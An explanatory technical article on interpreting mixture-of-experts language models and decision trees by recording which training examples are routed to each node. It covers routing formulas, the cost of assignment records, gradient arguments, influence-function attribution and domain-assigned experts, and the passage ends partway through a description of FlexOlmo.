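# Describing a network's nodes by the training data routed to them

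## Nodes, routing and the data that reaches a node

Some neural networks send each input through only some of their parts. Anyone who runs such a network can record which inputs went through a part and use those inputs, in their original form, to describe it. The description may be a list of frequent words, a word cloud, a few sample passages or a written summary. The method matters most for large language models, which predict text piece by piece, because many now have a mixture-of-experts design. In this design, some layers contain parallel subnetworks, called experts, and only a few experts process each piece of text. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, report that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis all had this design.

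In a hypothetical small language model, one layer has eight experts. A researcher who wants to know what the experts have learned runs a large body of text through the model and finds that expert 5 receives mostly closing brackets and fragments of the markup used to typeset equations. This shows only what reaches the expert. Expert 5 may well have learned to finish formulas, but to conclude that, she has to make several assumptions about how an expert's input relates to what it does.

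### What a network does to an input

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the token's hidden state. Every layer then changes it by addition, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out as follows:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

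The attention update brings in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward update works on each token's hidden state separately, and in a mixture-of-experts model the experts perform this update. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are its prediction of the next token.

In gpt-oss-20b, an openly released model with 24 layers, a hidden state consists of 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The main reason nobody can read this list is that its numbers lack known meanings, not that it is long. A digital photograph is a longer list, but each number in it has a known meaning, the amount of red, green or blue at one point. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an essay on image networks, draws this contrast between the input layer and the hidden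 layers, each of which forms a new representation of the input. Training determines what each number in a hidden state stands for. Networks represent more concepts than they have numbers, so a single number often varies with several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

The original example is text that somebody wrote, so it can be read without decoding. Each token keeps its position through all the layers, so the hidden state at position 212 in layer 15 belongs to the token at position 212 in the text. A log of the positions routed to an expert is therefore enough to find the corresponding words.

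The words only identify the hidden states that reached the node, though. By the middle of the network, a token's hidden state contains a good deal of information about the surrounding text. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b chose for the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. A researcher who keeps only the bare token would file both cases under "apple" and miss the difference in context.

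### Nodes, routers and paths

Here, a node is any part of a network that an input can pass through or skip. Routing means choosing which nodes will process each input. In a mixture of experts, a small component called the router chooses nodes by scoring each one for the current input. An input's path is the sequence of nodes it passes through from layer to layer.

Decision trees are the simplest networks of this kind. Their routing is hard, meaning that each fork sends an input down exactly one branch. A tree for loan applications might compare the applicant's income with a threshold, then check for missed payments, and end in a leaf that holds the decision. Each application reaches exactly one leaf, so no two leaves share an application. The conditions along the path to a leaf, such as "income above 30,000, no missed payments", specify exactly which applications reach it, so a reader can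 describe them without looking at any.

Soft weighting is the other extreme, where the router gives every expert some positive weight and the layer blends all their outputs in those proportions. Early mixtures of experts often worked this way, as the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) recounts, while modern ones usually select only some of the experts. Under soft weighting, every example reaches every node, perhaps with a weight of 60 per cent at one and half a per cent at another. A researcher can still list the examples for each node, but she has to choose a cut-off weight, and the list depends on that choice.

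Large language models mostly use top-k routing, in which only the k highest-scoring experts process a token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes a layer that sets all the other scores to minus infinity. This makes those experts' weights exactly zero, so the computer can skip them. The aim was to reduce computation, and it still is. OLMoE, a fully open model described in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), has 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but uses only 1.3 billion of them for any one token. As a by-product of this saving, a researcher can also list each expert's tokens, though nobody designed the division to be readable.

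Top-k routing gives each expert a definite list of tokens, but the lists overlap when each token goes to several experts. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token, while gpt-oss-20b has 32 and uses 4, so the average expert in both models processes one token in eight. In the models described in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), each expert has a limited capacity, and a token skips the layer if its chosen expert is full. The router therefore assigns some tokens, typically fewer than one in a hundred, to an expert that doesn't process them.

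The number of possible paths through a mixture of experts grows quickly with the number of layers, because each layer's router selects experts separately. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, define a path by the top-ranked expert in each layer and count about 10²⁹ possible paths for 24 layers of 16 experts, far more than the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a large training run. Paths can still be informative. Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found different routes for colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something, and colons in times of day.

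### The mixture-of-experts layer in formulas

Let h be the hidden state of one token as it enters the layer, and let E₁ to Eₙ be the n experts. The router is a grid of trained numbers, W, with one row for each expert. Multiplying W by h gives one score per expert:

s = W h

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

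The layer then selects the set T of the k experts with the largest weights. Only these experts process h, and the output is the sum of their results, each multiplied by its weight:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the experts i in T

This output y is the feed-forward update that the layer adds to the hidden state. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs only the first two experts and returns 0.64 E₁(h) + 0.24 E₂(h). Fedus and colleagues compute the softmax over all the experts, as above, whereas gpt-oss-20b computes it over only the selected ones, which would change the two weights to about 0.73 and 0.27. Both methods select the same experts.

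Without a correction, training tends to concentrate on a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the experts the router selects more often early in training improve faster, so the router then selects them even more. Developers therefore commonly add a load-balancing loss to the training objective, which pushes the router towards sending each expert an equal share of tokens. Fedus and colleagues use the loss α · n · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

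W and the experts are separate sets of numbers in the formulas. W determines where a token goes, and expert Eᵢ processes the tokens sent to it. Training adjusts W and the experts together, so they will usually be related, but a reader can't deduce one from the other using the formulas alone.

### Why an ordinary network offers no such lists

In an ordinary, or dense, network, every input reaches every neuron. The same parameters process a recipe, a contract and a line of code. A log of which examples reached each neuron would therefore list every example for every neuron. Researchers often rank examples by how strongly they activate a given neuron, but activation is a matter of degree, so they still have to choose a cut-off.

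Parts of a mixture-of-experts model are dense, meaning that they process every token. The attention layers are dense, and some models also have an always-active feed-forward block beside the experts, as *OpenMoE* (2024) describes for an early open model. No particular subset of the training data is routed to such a block, so there is none to list for it. The routed share of the parameters is still large. In gpt-oss-20b, the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts, hold 19.1 of the 20.9 billion parameters.

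### From the examples to the computation

The researcher with the list of brackets wants to say what expert 5 computes. Written out in full, her inference has five premises:

1. These examples reached the node.
2. They shaped its weights.
3. They share something that words can capture.
4. That shared thing governs what the router sends there.
5. Knowing it tells us what the node computes.

Each premise can fail while all the earlier ones hold.

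Even if the log is accurate and the brackets did reach expert 5, they may not have influenced its training. If the researcher made the log by running the finished model on new text, the expert learned nothing from these particular brackets, because its training was already over. Examples routed to it during training could have influenced it. *OpenMoE* notes that with top-k routing, back-propagation (the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter) updates only the experts that the router activated. Whether the logged examples come from training matters for a claim that the expert learned its job from them, but not for a description of what the finished expert does.

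Even if the examples did shape the weights, they may have no common subject. A third of them could be closing brackets, another third surnames, and the rest days of the week. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, distinguish two accounts of what an expert specialises in: a single coherent domain, or a collection of narrow, unrelated ones. They point out that text contains far more narrow categories than a layer has experts, so many categories must share an expert under either account. The open question is whether the categories that share an expert are related. The examples may also belong together only as hidden states. The router multiplies h by W, so similar hidden states receive similar scores, as Wang and colleagues prove, but people may have no word for the similarity.

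Even if every example on the researcher's list is a closing bracket in formula code, the router may be responding to something else that accompanies those brackets, such as a position deep inside a nested expression. In that case, brackets in simple formulas would go to other experts, and letters in deeply nested formulas would go to expert 5. Her description would fit every example she had collected but mispredict the next ones. This is possible because of the formula s = W h. As Ye and colleagues point out, any component of the hidden state at right angles to all the rows of W does not change the scores. A property can therefore be obvious in every example but have no influence on the routing, if the model stores it entirely in that component.

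Even a description that predicts without error which tokens will reach expert 5 describes only the behaviour of W, not what the expert does with those tokens. The expert might be tracking how many brackets remain open, or preparing the word that follows the formula. It might also be doing almost nothing. Herbst and colleagues warn that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output may be close to zero. An expert can also have a specific function while receiving varied tokens. One OLMoE expert in their study promotes closing braces in formula code, although it receives tokens of all kinds.

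## How to record which original examples reach each node

The first of the researcher's five premises, that the brackets reached expert 5, is the only one she can settle by keeping records. She needs an assignment record, a table that links every original example to the nodes that processed it. Keeping one is common practice, not a named method. Lasy and colleagues cite papers from 2021, 2022 and 2024 that counted which tokens went to which experts.

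### The procedure

The text has already become hidden states by the time a router makes its choice, so the recording software has to give each token an identifier beforehand and carry it along while the model runs.

1. Give every document an identifier and cut the document into tokens. A token's own identifier is the document's identifier plus the token's position in the document.
2. Arrange the tokens into the sequences that the model will process, and arrange the identifiers in the same order.
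3. Run the model. Whenever a router has chosen, write one row for each chosen expert, with the token's identifier, the layer, the expert's number, its rank among the chosen experts and its routing weight.
4. After the run, sort the rows by layer and expert, and use the identifiers to fetch the original text.

If the hypothetical model with eight experts uses two of them per token, the rows for a closing bracket and the equals sign after it might look like this:

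| Document | Position | Layer | Rank | Expert | Weight | Text, after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 212 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 | } |
| 17 | 212 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | } |
| 17 | 213 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.58 | = |
| 17 | 213 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.42 | = |

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because software often packs several short documents into one sequence and cuts long documents into pieces. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) packed 250,000 tokens of web text into 625 sequences of 400 tokens each. The 212th token in such a sequence may be the 30th token of its third document. The software should also leave out padding, the dummy tokens that fill short sequences.

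*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) gives a routing record for the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." In the model's first layer, "The" went to expert 224 with a weight of 0.77 and to expert 4 with a weight of 0.23. "Film" went to expert 136 with a weight of 0.95, and "December" went to an expert whose most common tokens were names of months. "Was" and "received" went to the same pair of experts.

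The weights in this example show why the record needs more than expert numbers. If the two weights for "film" add up to one, as they do for "The", its second expert had a weight of only 0.05. A plain count would nevertheless put "film" on both experts' lists. Plain counts are fine for some purposes. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) uses them, without the weights, to measure how evenly a layer uses its experts. If fₑ is expert e's share of all the selections in a layer with G experts, the two measures are:

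effective number of experts = exp(−Σ fₑ log fₑ)

maximum load = G · (the largest fₑ)

If the router uses all G experts equally, the effective number of experts is G and the maximum load is 1. Four experts with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give an effective number of about 3.6 and a maximum load of 1.6. An expert has to do its computation whenever the router selects it, whatever its weight, so counting selections measures its workload. Weights do matter when describing an expert, because its list of examples can change a good deal once the researcher removes the rows with low weights. She should also note whether the model computes its softmax over all the experts or only over the selected ones.

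Ranks can't replace expert numbers. Bistras and Johnson tested this on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open Google model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer. They trained small dictionaries, which are sets of directions that add up to an approximation of an expert's output. Separate dictionaries for each expert accounted for 51.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs. Separate dictionaries for each rank, with the same total number of directions, accounted for 48.1 per cent. The figure fell to 38.7 per cent when they kept one dictionary per expert but reshuffled the expert numbers for every sequence.

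The column of expert numbers contains information about what the experts produce. Bistras and Johnson point out that some of this information is trivial, because each expert in this model can write into at most a quarter of the hidden state's dimensions, and anyone who knows the expert knows which quarter. They did not test whether the directions mean anything to a person.

Some quantities are lost unless the software records them during the run. Herbst and colleagues, for instance, rank passages by the routing weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector, because a high weight on an output near zero changes almost nothing. A researcher who wants this ranking has to record the output's length in another column or run the model again.

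### What the record costs

The record is small compared with the network's internal data. In gpt-oss-20b, each token meets 24 layers and 4 of the 32 experts in each. For 10 million tokens, the number of choices is:

10,000,000 × 24 × 4 = 960,000,000

One byte can hold 256 values, enough to number 32 experts, so the choices take up 0.96 gigabytes. This assumes the software writes them in a fixed order, so that a byte's position in the file gives the token, layer and rank. Routing weights at two bytes each would add 1.92 gigabytes. A table that lists every identifier in every row would be several times larger. A model with more than 256 experts in a layer would need two bytes per choice.

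Storing the hidden states instead would take about 1.4 terabytes for 10 million tokens, at 2,880 numbers per layer and two bytes per number. That is more than 1,400 times the size of the list of choices. The text itself takes up perhaps 40 megabytes. A researcher can therefore keep the list and the text on a laptop, and recompute hidden states only for the few passages where she needs them.

Storage becomes a serious concern only for a complete training run. At the same rate, 10 trillion tokens would produce 960 terabytes of routing choices. A developer could store that much, but would more likely log a random sample.

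### Logging during training or replaying afterwards

The software can log where the router sends each example while the model is learning from it, or replay text through the finished model and record where the router sends it then. The two records may differ for the same passage because training changes the router along with the experts. A passage that went to expert 2 in the first week of training might go to expert 5 in the finished model, so a training log needs a column for the training step.

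Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens from two large web collections, C4 and HPLT, through six finished models, and about 10 million through gpt-oss-20b for their study of paths. Lasy and colleagues ran the Pile, a mix of web pages, books, papers and code, through gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues used a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, and Bistras and Johnson ran 10 million tokens of C4 through Gemma.

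Replayed text may or may not have been training data. OpenAI has not released gpt-oss-20b's training text, so outsiders can't tell which passages of the Pile it included. OLMoE's training data is public, but Lasy and colleagues used it only to train sparse autoencoders, which are separate models used to find recognisable features in hidden states. They used the Pile to study routing in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. The lists in these studies therefore contain text of the same general kind as the training data, and perhaps some of the training data itself.

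Replaying OLMoE's own training data would ensure that every example on a researcher's list was a training example, but the routes would still be those of the finished model. To see how the routes developed, she could run one sample through checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. For a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, the routing choices for 10 million tokens at twenty checkpoints would take up about 19 gigabytes. Lasy and colleagues suggest this kind of tracking as future work.

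A replay can also differ slightly from the model's normal operation. Ye and colleagues loaded most of their models in 16-bit precision but loaded GLM-4.5-Air, the largest, in 8-bit. Coarser rounding shifts the router's scores a little, which can swap the last chosen expert and the first rejected one when their scores are nearly equal. The record should therefore state the numerical precision of the run.

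### Why a token needs its passage

The identifier leads to a single token, but the researcher should also fetch the surrounding text, because the route depends on context, as it did for "apple" in gpt-oss-20b. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The overlap was 14.3 per cent at each of the first two routing steps and 33.3 per cent at the next. Overlap is the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both sets, so two sets of four experts with one in common would score 14.3 per cent. The few shared experts mostly handled determiners and other function words. This example covers one word in two phrases, in one experimental model, so it does not show how common the effect is.

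Ye and colleagues found in six models that the part of the hidden state that affects the router's scores revealed much less about the token's identity than the rest did, and very little in the middle layers. A list of bare tokens from a middle layer therefore probably omits most of what affected the router's scores.

Lasy and colleagues collect a window of text centred on each token. The words after a bracket help a reader understand the passage, but they can't have affected where the bracket was routed, because attention in a language model that predicts the next token brings in information only from earlier positions. If the brackets on expert 5's list have nothing in common except the words that follow them, the router must have responded to earlier signs that those words were coming.

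The relevant earlier text may also be far back. A bracket's route could depend on a heading 300 words above it, which a 20-word window would leave out. This is a good reason to record identifiers rather than ready-made excerpts, since the researcher can then lengthen the window whenever a list makes no sense.

### Routing viewers

Some programs display the record directly on the text. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) presents a library for building mixtures of experts from existing models, including a viewer with two levels of detail. The coarse view colours each token by the expert that received the most votes across the layers. The detailed view shows each expert's percentage for the token, either layer by layer or on average.

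Counting votes across layers makes sense for models built with one of MixtureKit's main methods, which takes several versions of a model, each trained on different data, and turns their feed-forward layers into experts. Expert 2 therefore comes from the same source model in every layer. In a mixture trained as a whole, such as gpt-oss-20b, expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next share only the number, so colouring tokens by a vote across layers would produce a meaningless picture. Ye and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary and reorder the experts in every layer of their path diagrams so that the lines cross less often.

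Alderson built a simpler viewer as a weekend project. He modified llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, to report which experts are used for each token at each layer. He warns that the result may contain serious mistakes. He noticed that about a quarter of the experts never activated during any one short prompt, and that it was a different quarter each time.

Short texts would produce gaps like this even if routing were random. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, about a quarter of the experts would still be unused after 21 tokens. An expert's absence from a short record is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing. In a much larger sample of 50 batches, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* found only 3 experts out of 8,192 that received no tokens.

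### Trees that divide their data exactly

Assignment records are simplest for decision trees, where each example ends in exactly one leaf. Suppose a bank trains the loan tree on 1,000 past applications. The income threshold sends 400 of them to one leaf, and the question about missed payments splits the other 600 into leaves of 450 and 150. The counts for the three leaves add up to 1,000. In a mixture-of-experts layer that uses four experts per token, each token appears in four lists, so the lists add up to four times the number of tokens.

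The usual training method for trees also makes clear whether an example reached a node during training or only afterwards. The method chooses each question using the training examples that reached that node, and a leaf's decision is typically the majority outcome among its examples. The 450 applications on the list are therefore both the examples that reached the leaf and the ones that set its decision.

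Exact division has the drawback that each level leaves fewer examples per node. Frosst and Hinton note in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) that the lower nodes of a tree receive only a very small fraction of the data, so they tend to overfit, or pick up accidents of their few examples. A balanced tree with eight levels of questions has 256 leaves, so with 60,000 training examples the average leaf would receive about 234.

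### Soft trees, where every example reaches every leaf

Frosst and Hinton's own tree is soft: each fork divides an input's probability between its two branches. For an input x, such as the pixels of an image, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is:

p = σ(β(x · w + b))

Here w is a grid of trained weights called a filter, b is a trained offset, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β pushes the probabilities at each decision closer to 0 or 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. After training, each leaf holds a set of probabilities for the possible answers that is the same for every input.

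For example, an image might go right at the first fork of a two-level tree with probability 0.9. At the second level, it might go right with probability 0.8 at the right fork and 0.3 at the left fork. The four leaves, from left to right, then receive it with probabilities 0.07, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.72. Because σ never returns exactly 0 or 1, every image reaches every leaf with nonzero probability. The record can either store a weight for every leaf or assign the image only to the most probable leaf, which here is the last one.

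Frosst and Hinton faced the same choice when they used the tree to classify images. Averaging the answers of all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but explaining a classification would then involve every filter in the tree. They used the answer from the most probable leaf instead, so an explanation needs only the filters along one path. A record that assigns each image to its most probable leaf matches this procedure but not the training. During training, the loss weighted every leaf by its path probability, so the image in the example also had a small effect on the other three leaves.

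They also added a penalty against forks that send nearly all examples to one side, like the load-balancing loss in a mixture of experts. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, because a fork near the bottom may have only two classes of unequal size left to separate.

The filters multiply the image's pixels directly, so they can be displayed and read as images. In a tree that Frosst and Hinton trained on handwritten digits, one of the lower forks only had to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter responded to the two places where extra ink would join the ends of a 3 and make it an 8, so the fork's weights and the examples that reached it both indicated what it separated. This check is harder on a mixture of experts, because the router's rows multiply a hidden state whose numbers have no known meanings.

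The readable tree, with eight levels, classified 94.45 per cent of the test digits correctly, against 99.21 per cent for a conventional network. Training the tree partly on the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76 per cent. The improved tree approximates the network's predictions but computes them in a completely different way, so its nodes don't explain how the network works.

### Naming a tree's nodes and testing the names

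*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) keeps the network and turns only its last layer into a tree. In an image classifier, this layer has one row of weights for each class, such as "dog" or "ship". The method scales the rows to equal length, pairs the most similar ones, and keeps joining the most similar groups until a single root remains. Each inner node's weights are the average of the rows beneath it. An image's probability of going to a child node depends on how well its hidden state matches the child's weights, and the model predicts the class whose path has the highest probability. An extra term in the training loss trains the network to give correct paths higher probability.

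The resulting trees are about as accurate as the original networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one tree scored 76.60 per cent and its original network scored 77.23 per cent. Sending each image down a single branch at every fork would give a definite list of the examples that reach each node. Doing so made little difference to accuracy on a task with ten classes, but on one with 200 classes it reduced the accuracy of a large network's tree from 67.72 to 64.39 per cent.

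The clustering produces unnamed groups. Wan and colleagues propose names using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general. They take the most specific category that covers all the classes below a node, so a node above "dog" and "cat" is named "mammal". These names are only guesses, because WordNet has few terms for shape or setting, and a network may well group pencils with wires because both are cylindrical, or fish with boats because both appear in water.

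They therefore test each name in four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the node, for example that it separates animals from vehicles.
2. Collect images of classes that the network never saw in training but that fall under the hypothesis, such as elephants.
3. Pass the images through the node and note which child each one goes to.
4. Calculate the share that went to the predicted child. If it is low, try another hypothesis.

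They applied this test to four nodes of one network trained on ten classes, using images from a different collection. For comparison, they checked how often the ordinary network's final answer was in the right category.

| Proposed meaning of the node | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
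| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

With a larger network and another set of unseen classes, the animal-or-vehicle node sent 80 to 95 per cent of the images to the predicted side. The names therefore have some predictive value for classes that weren't used to choose them, which a list of training examples can't establish. Their accuracy varies widely, though. "Placental or vertebrate" is right little more than half the time, and it was a poor name to begin with, since placental mammals are vertebrates. A low score can mean that the name is wrong, or that it fits the training classes but the node doesn't separate new classes in the same way.

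Wan and colleagues also recorded the paths of images that were neither animals nor vehicles. The tree sent 88 per cent of the seashore photographs to its branch for vehicles against a blue background, mostly to "ship", although they contained no ship. It classified 90 per cent of the teddy bears as animals, most often as dogs. The node that separates animals from vehicles evidently also responds to water and fur. The four-step test would not have revealed this, because it uses only images that fit one of the two names.

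The names also depend on the network. In the larger network's tree, all the animals were on one side and all the vehicles on the other. A smaller, less accurate network trained on the same ten classes produced a tree that grouped frogs and cats with aeroplanes. Wan and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have more sensible hierarchies, but this comparison involves only two networks.

### A small record for calculations

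A record with hundreds of millions of rows is hard to check by hand, so a small example is useful. Suppose 10,000 word occurrences pass through one layer and node A receives 2,000 of them, or 20 per cent. Each appearance of a word in the text counts separately, so a word that appears 30 times accounts for 30 of the 10,000.

The researcher should keep the 8,000 occurrences that went elsewhere. She could work out from node A's list alone how often "the" appears at node A, but not whether it is more common there than in the rest of the text.

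## Which examples shaped a node's weights

The assignment record shows that the brackets reached expert 5, but the researcher also assumes that they shaped its weights. Replaying text after training can't have shaped the weights. If she logged the routing during training, however, she can use the layer's formula to work out which tokens could have changed the expert directly.

### The gradient of a routed layer

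A language model learns by gradient descent. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's predictions were on a batch of text. The gradient of L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The layer's output for one token is y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the set T of selected experts. Let θ₅ stand for the weights inside expert 5, J₅ for the table of derivatives of its output with respect to those weights, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to y. By the chain rule, the token's direct contribution to the gradient for θ₅ is:

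p₅ J₅ᵀ g, if expert 5 is in T

0, if expert 5 is not in T

A token makes no direct contribution to an unselected expert's weights because that expert's output does not appear in the sum. In the earlier example with four experts, experts 1 and 2 would receive contributions scaled by 0.64 and 0.24, and experts 3 and 4 would receive none. So if a token is missing from expert 5's complete training log, it made no direct contribution to that expert's weights.

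The tokens on the list contributed very unequally. Other things being equal, a token with a routing weight of 0.05 contributes one nineteenth as much as a token with a weight of 0.95. If the model already predicted the text well, g is close to zero and the token barely changes the node's weights.

The gradient g also depends on text that comes after the token. In every layer but the last, attention carries the token's hidden state forward to later positions, so g also reflects errors in the predictions made there. For example, the router may send a bracket at position 212 to expert 5 using only the text up to that point. Training may then adjust expert 5's weights to reduce a prediction error at position 300, even if the token at position 300 went to another expert.

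### What the gradient leaves out

The zero applies only to expert 5's weights, and only to the direct contribution at one training step. The expert's input h comes from the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first hidden state) and all the earlier layers. A recipe that never reaches expert 5 still updates the attention in those layers, so the next bracket reaches expert 5 with a slightly different hidden state. The recipe also changes later layers, which alters g. Over a long training run, text that expert 5 never processed can change both its inputs and the corrections it receives.

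The router learns from everything as well. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, note that a typical mixture of experts trains its router together with all the experts on the full dataset. When the softmax covers all the experts, even an unselected expert j gets a gradient for its row of W:

−pⱼ (g · y) h

If making the layer's output larger would lower the loss, g · y is negative, so the training step lowers expert j's score for similar tokens. Computing the softmax over only the selected experts removes this term. A load-balancing loss like that of Fedus and colleagues still affects every row, because it includes each expert's average weight over all tokens. So text routed to other experts helps determine which text expert 5 will receive.

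An expert may also keep traces of text that the router no longer sends it. For example, expert 5 might have received surnames in the first week of training and brackets ever since. Its final weights are its starting weights plus every training update, so they include the updates from the surnames, although later updates may have cancelled their effect.

An expert's weights can change at a training step even when no token reached it and its gradient is zero. This happens because some optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into weight updates, use a running average of past gradients and also shrink all weights slightly at each step.

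### Four relations between an example and a node

To say that an example "shaped" a node is ambiguous. At least four relations can hold between them, and each needs different evidence.

| Relation | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reached it | The node processed the example | A routing log |
| Updated it | The example's gradient changed the node's weights | A log of training updates |
| Would change it if removed | Training without the example would produce a different node | Retraining, or an estimate of its result |
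| Resembles what it now receives | The example is like those that the router currently sends there | A comparison with a replay |

An example can reach a node without updating its weights. This is true of every replayed example, and it can also happen during training if the developer has frozen the node, keeping its weights fixed while other weights change.

An example can update a node even if removing that example from the training data would make no noticeable difference. If expert 5 received a million nearly identical brackets, removing one would barely matter because the rest would have trained the expert in the same way. Conversely, removing a document that never reached expert 5 could change the expert's weights by changing the layers before it.

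A sentence that was never used in training may resemble what expert 5 now receives. The surnames it received in the first week of training updated its weights, but they no longer resemble its input. To claim that expert 5 learned its function from certain examples, a researcher has to show that those examples updated its weights, and usually also that training without them would have had a different result.

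### Estimating the effect of removing an example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model once with the example and once without it, then compare the results. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes this leave-one-out method as exact but infeasible, because it requires training so many models.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let n be the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(z) the gradient of the loss on example z, and H the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights change. Removing z would then shift the trained weights by approximately:

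H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z) / n

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a measured quantity gives the expected change in that quantity. To study expert 5, the researcher could choose a measure of its output on closing brackets as the quantity. The estimate assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the shift is small. H is far too large to compute for a big model, so practical methods approximate it.

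One such method is TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection and averages its scores over several trained models. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used it to find the training images behind two concepts in an image classifier. One concept was snakes. The other was a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. Their experiment had four stages:

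1. Train 20 copies of the classifier from different random starting points, on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs.
2. Train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect the concept from the hidden states of one layer.
3. Use TRAK to score every training image by its importance to the probe's predictions.
4. Remove the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrain the classifiers, and train new probes.

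The scores looked sensible for snakes, as the top images in deeper layers showed whole snakes and those in an early layer showed snake-like textures. Yet removing even the top 10,000 images, about 8 per cent of the training set, did not change the probes' accuracy for either concept. Konz and colleagues conclude that the network learns a concept from many examples and that no small group is essential. Most images had similar scores, which is consistent with this.

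The evidence has some weaknesses. The new probes were still trained on the original snake images, so they could have learned to recognise snakes from features, such as scales or curves, that the classifier had learned from other photographs. The training set contained only about 2,200 snakes, so at least 7,800 of the 10,000 images removed for that concept came from other classes. For the other concept, the validation set had only 20 images, so each image changed the measured accuracy by five percentage points. An attribution method that ranked the images badly could also produce this result, and Konz and colleagues used only TRAK.

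The study concerns directions in the hidden states of a dense network, so it doesn't establish how experts learn. If experts learn in a similar way, though, training without the 20 sample passages that a researcher prints beside expert 5 would probably produce an expert that does much the same thing.

Retraining also makes experts hard to compare, because their numbers are arbitrary. The bracket expert might be number 5 in one training run and number 2 in the next, and comparing the two experts numbered 5 would then wrongly suggest a large effect. Similarly, separately trained networks can represent the same concept along different directions, so Konz and colleagues compared the probes' accuracy instead of the directions. A researcher could match experts by their behaviour before comparing them.

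### Giving each expert its own data

A developer can also decide before training which data will update each expert. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) sorted text by source into eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each domain one expert in every layer. During training, the document's domain label replaces the router, so every token of a court opinion goes to the legal expert.

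This assignment never changes, so the gradient argument holds for the whole run, and only documents labelled as legal contribute directly to the legal expert's weights. The guarantee depends on the labels, so a document labelled as news trains the news expert even if it quotes a legal judgment at length.

But the shared attention layers and embeddings are trained on text from all eight domains. The legal expert therefore learns from hidden states shaped partly by medical papers and Reddit comments. Legal text also changes the shared layers, and those changes remain if the legal expert is deleted. For this reason, Gururangan and colleagues describe deleting an expert as simulating the removal of its domain.

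The guarantee also applies only during training. When the domain of a new text is unknown, the model estimates it and blends several experts. The legal expert may then process commercial contracts, so a list of the texts that reach it after training would include them, even though it was not trained on them.

FlexOlmo closes the path through the shared layers by freezing them. Shi and colleagues first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. The owner of a private dataset can then add an expert as follows:

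1. Copy the public model's feed-forward blocks to create a new expert beside the original, which serves as the public expert.
2. Freeze the public expert, the attention layers and everything else from the public model.
3. Train the new expert and its own row of the router on the private data.
4. Contribute the expert and the row to a combined model, without sharing the data.

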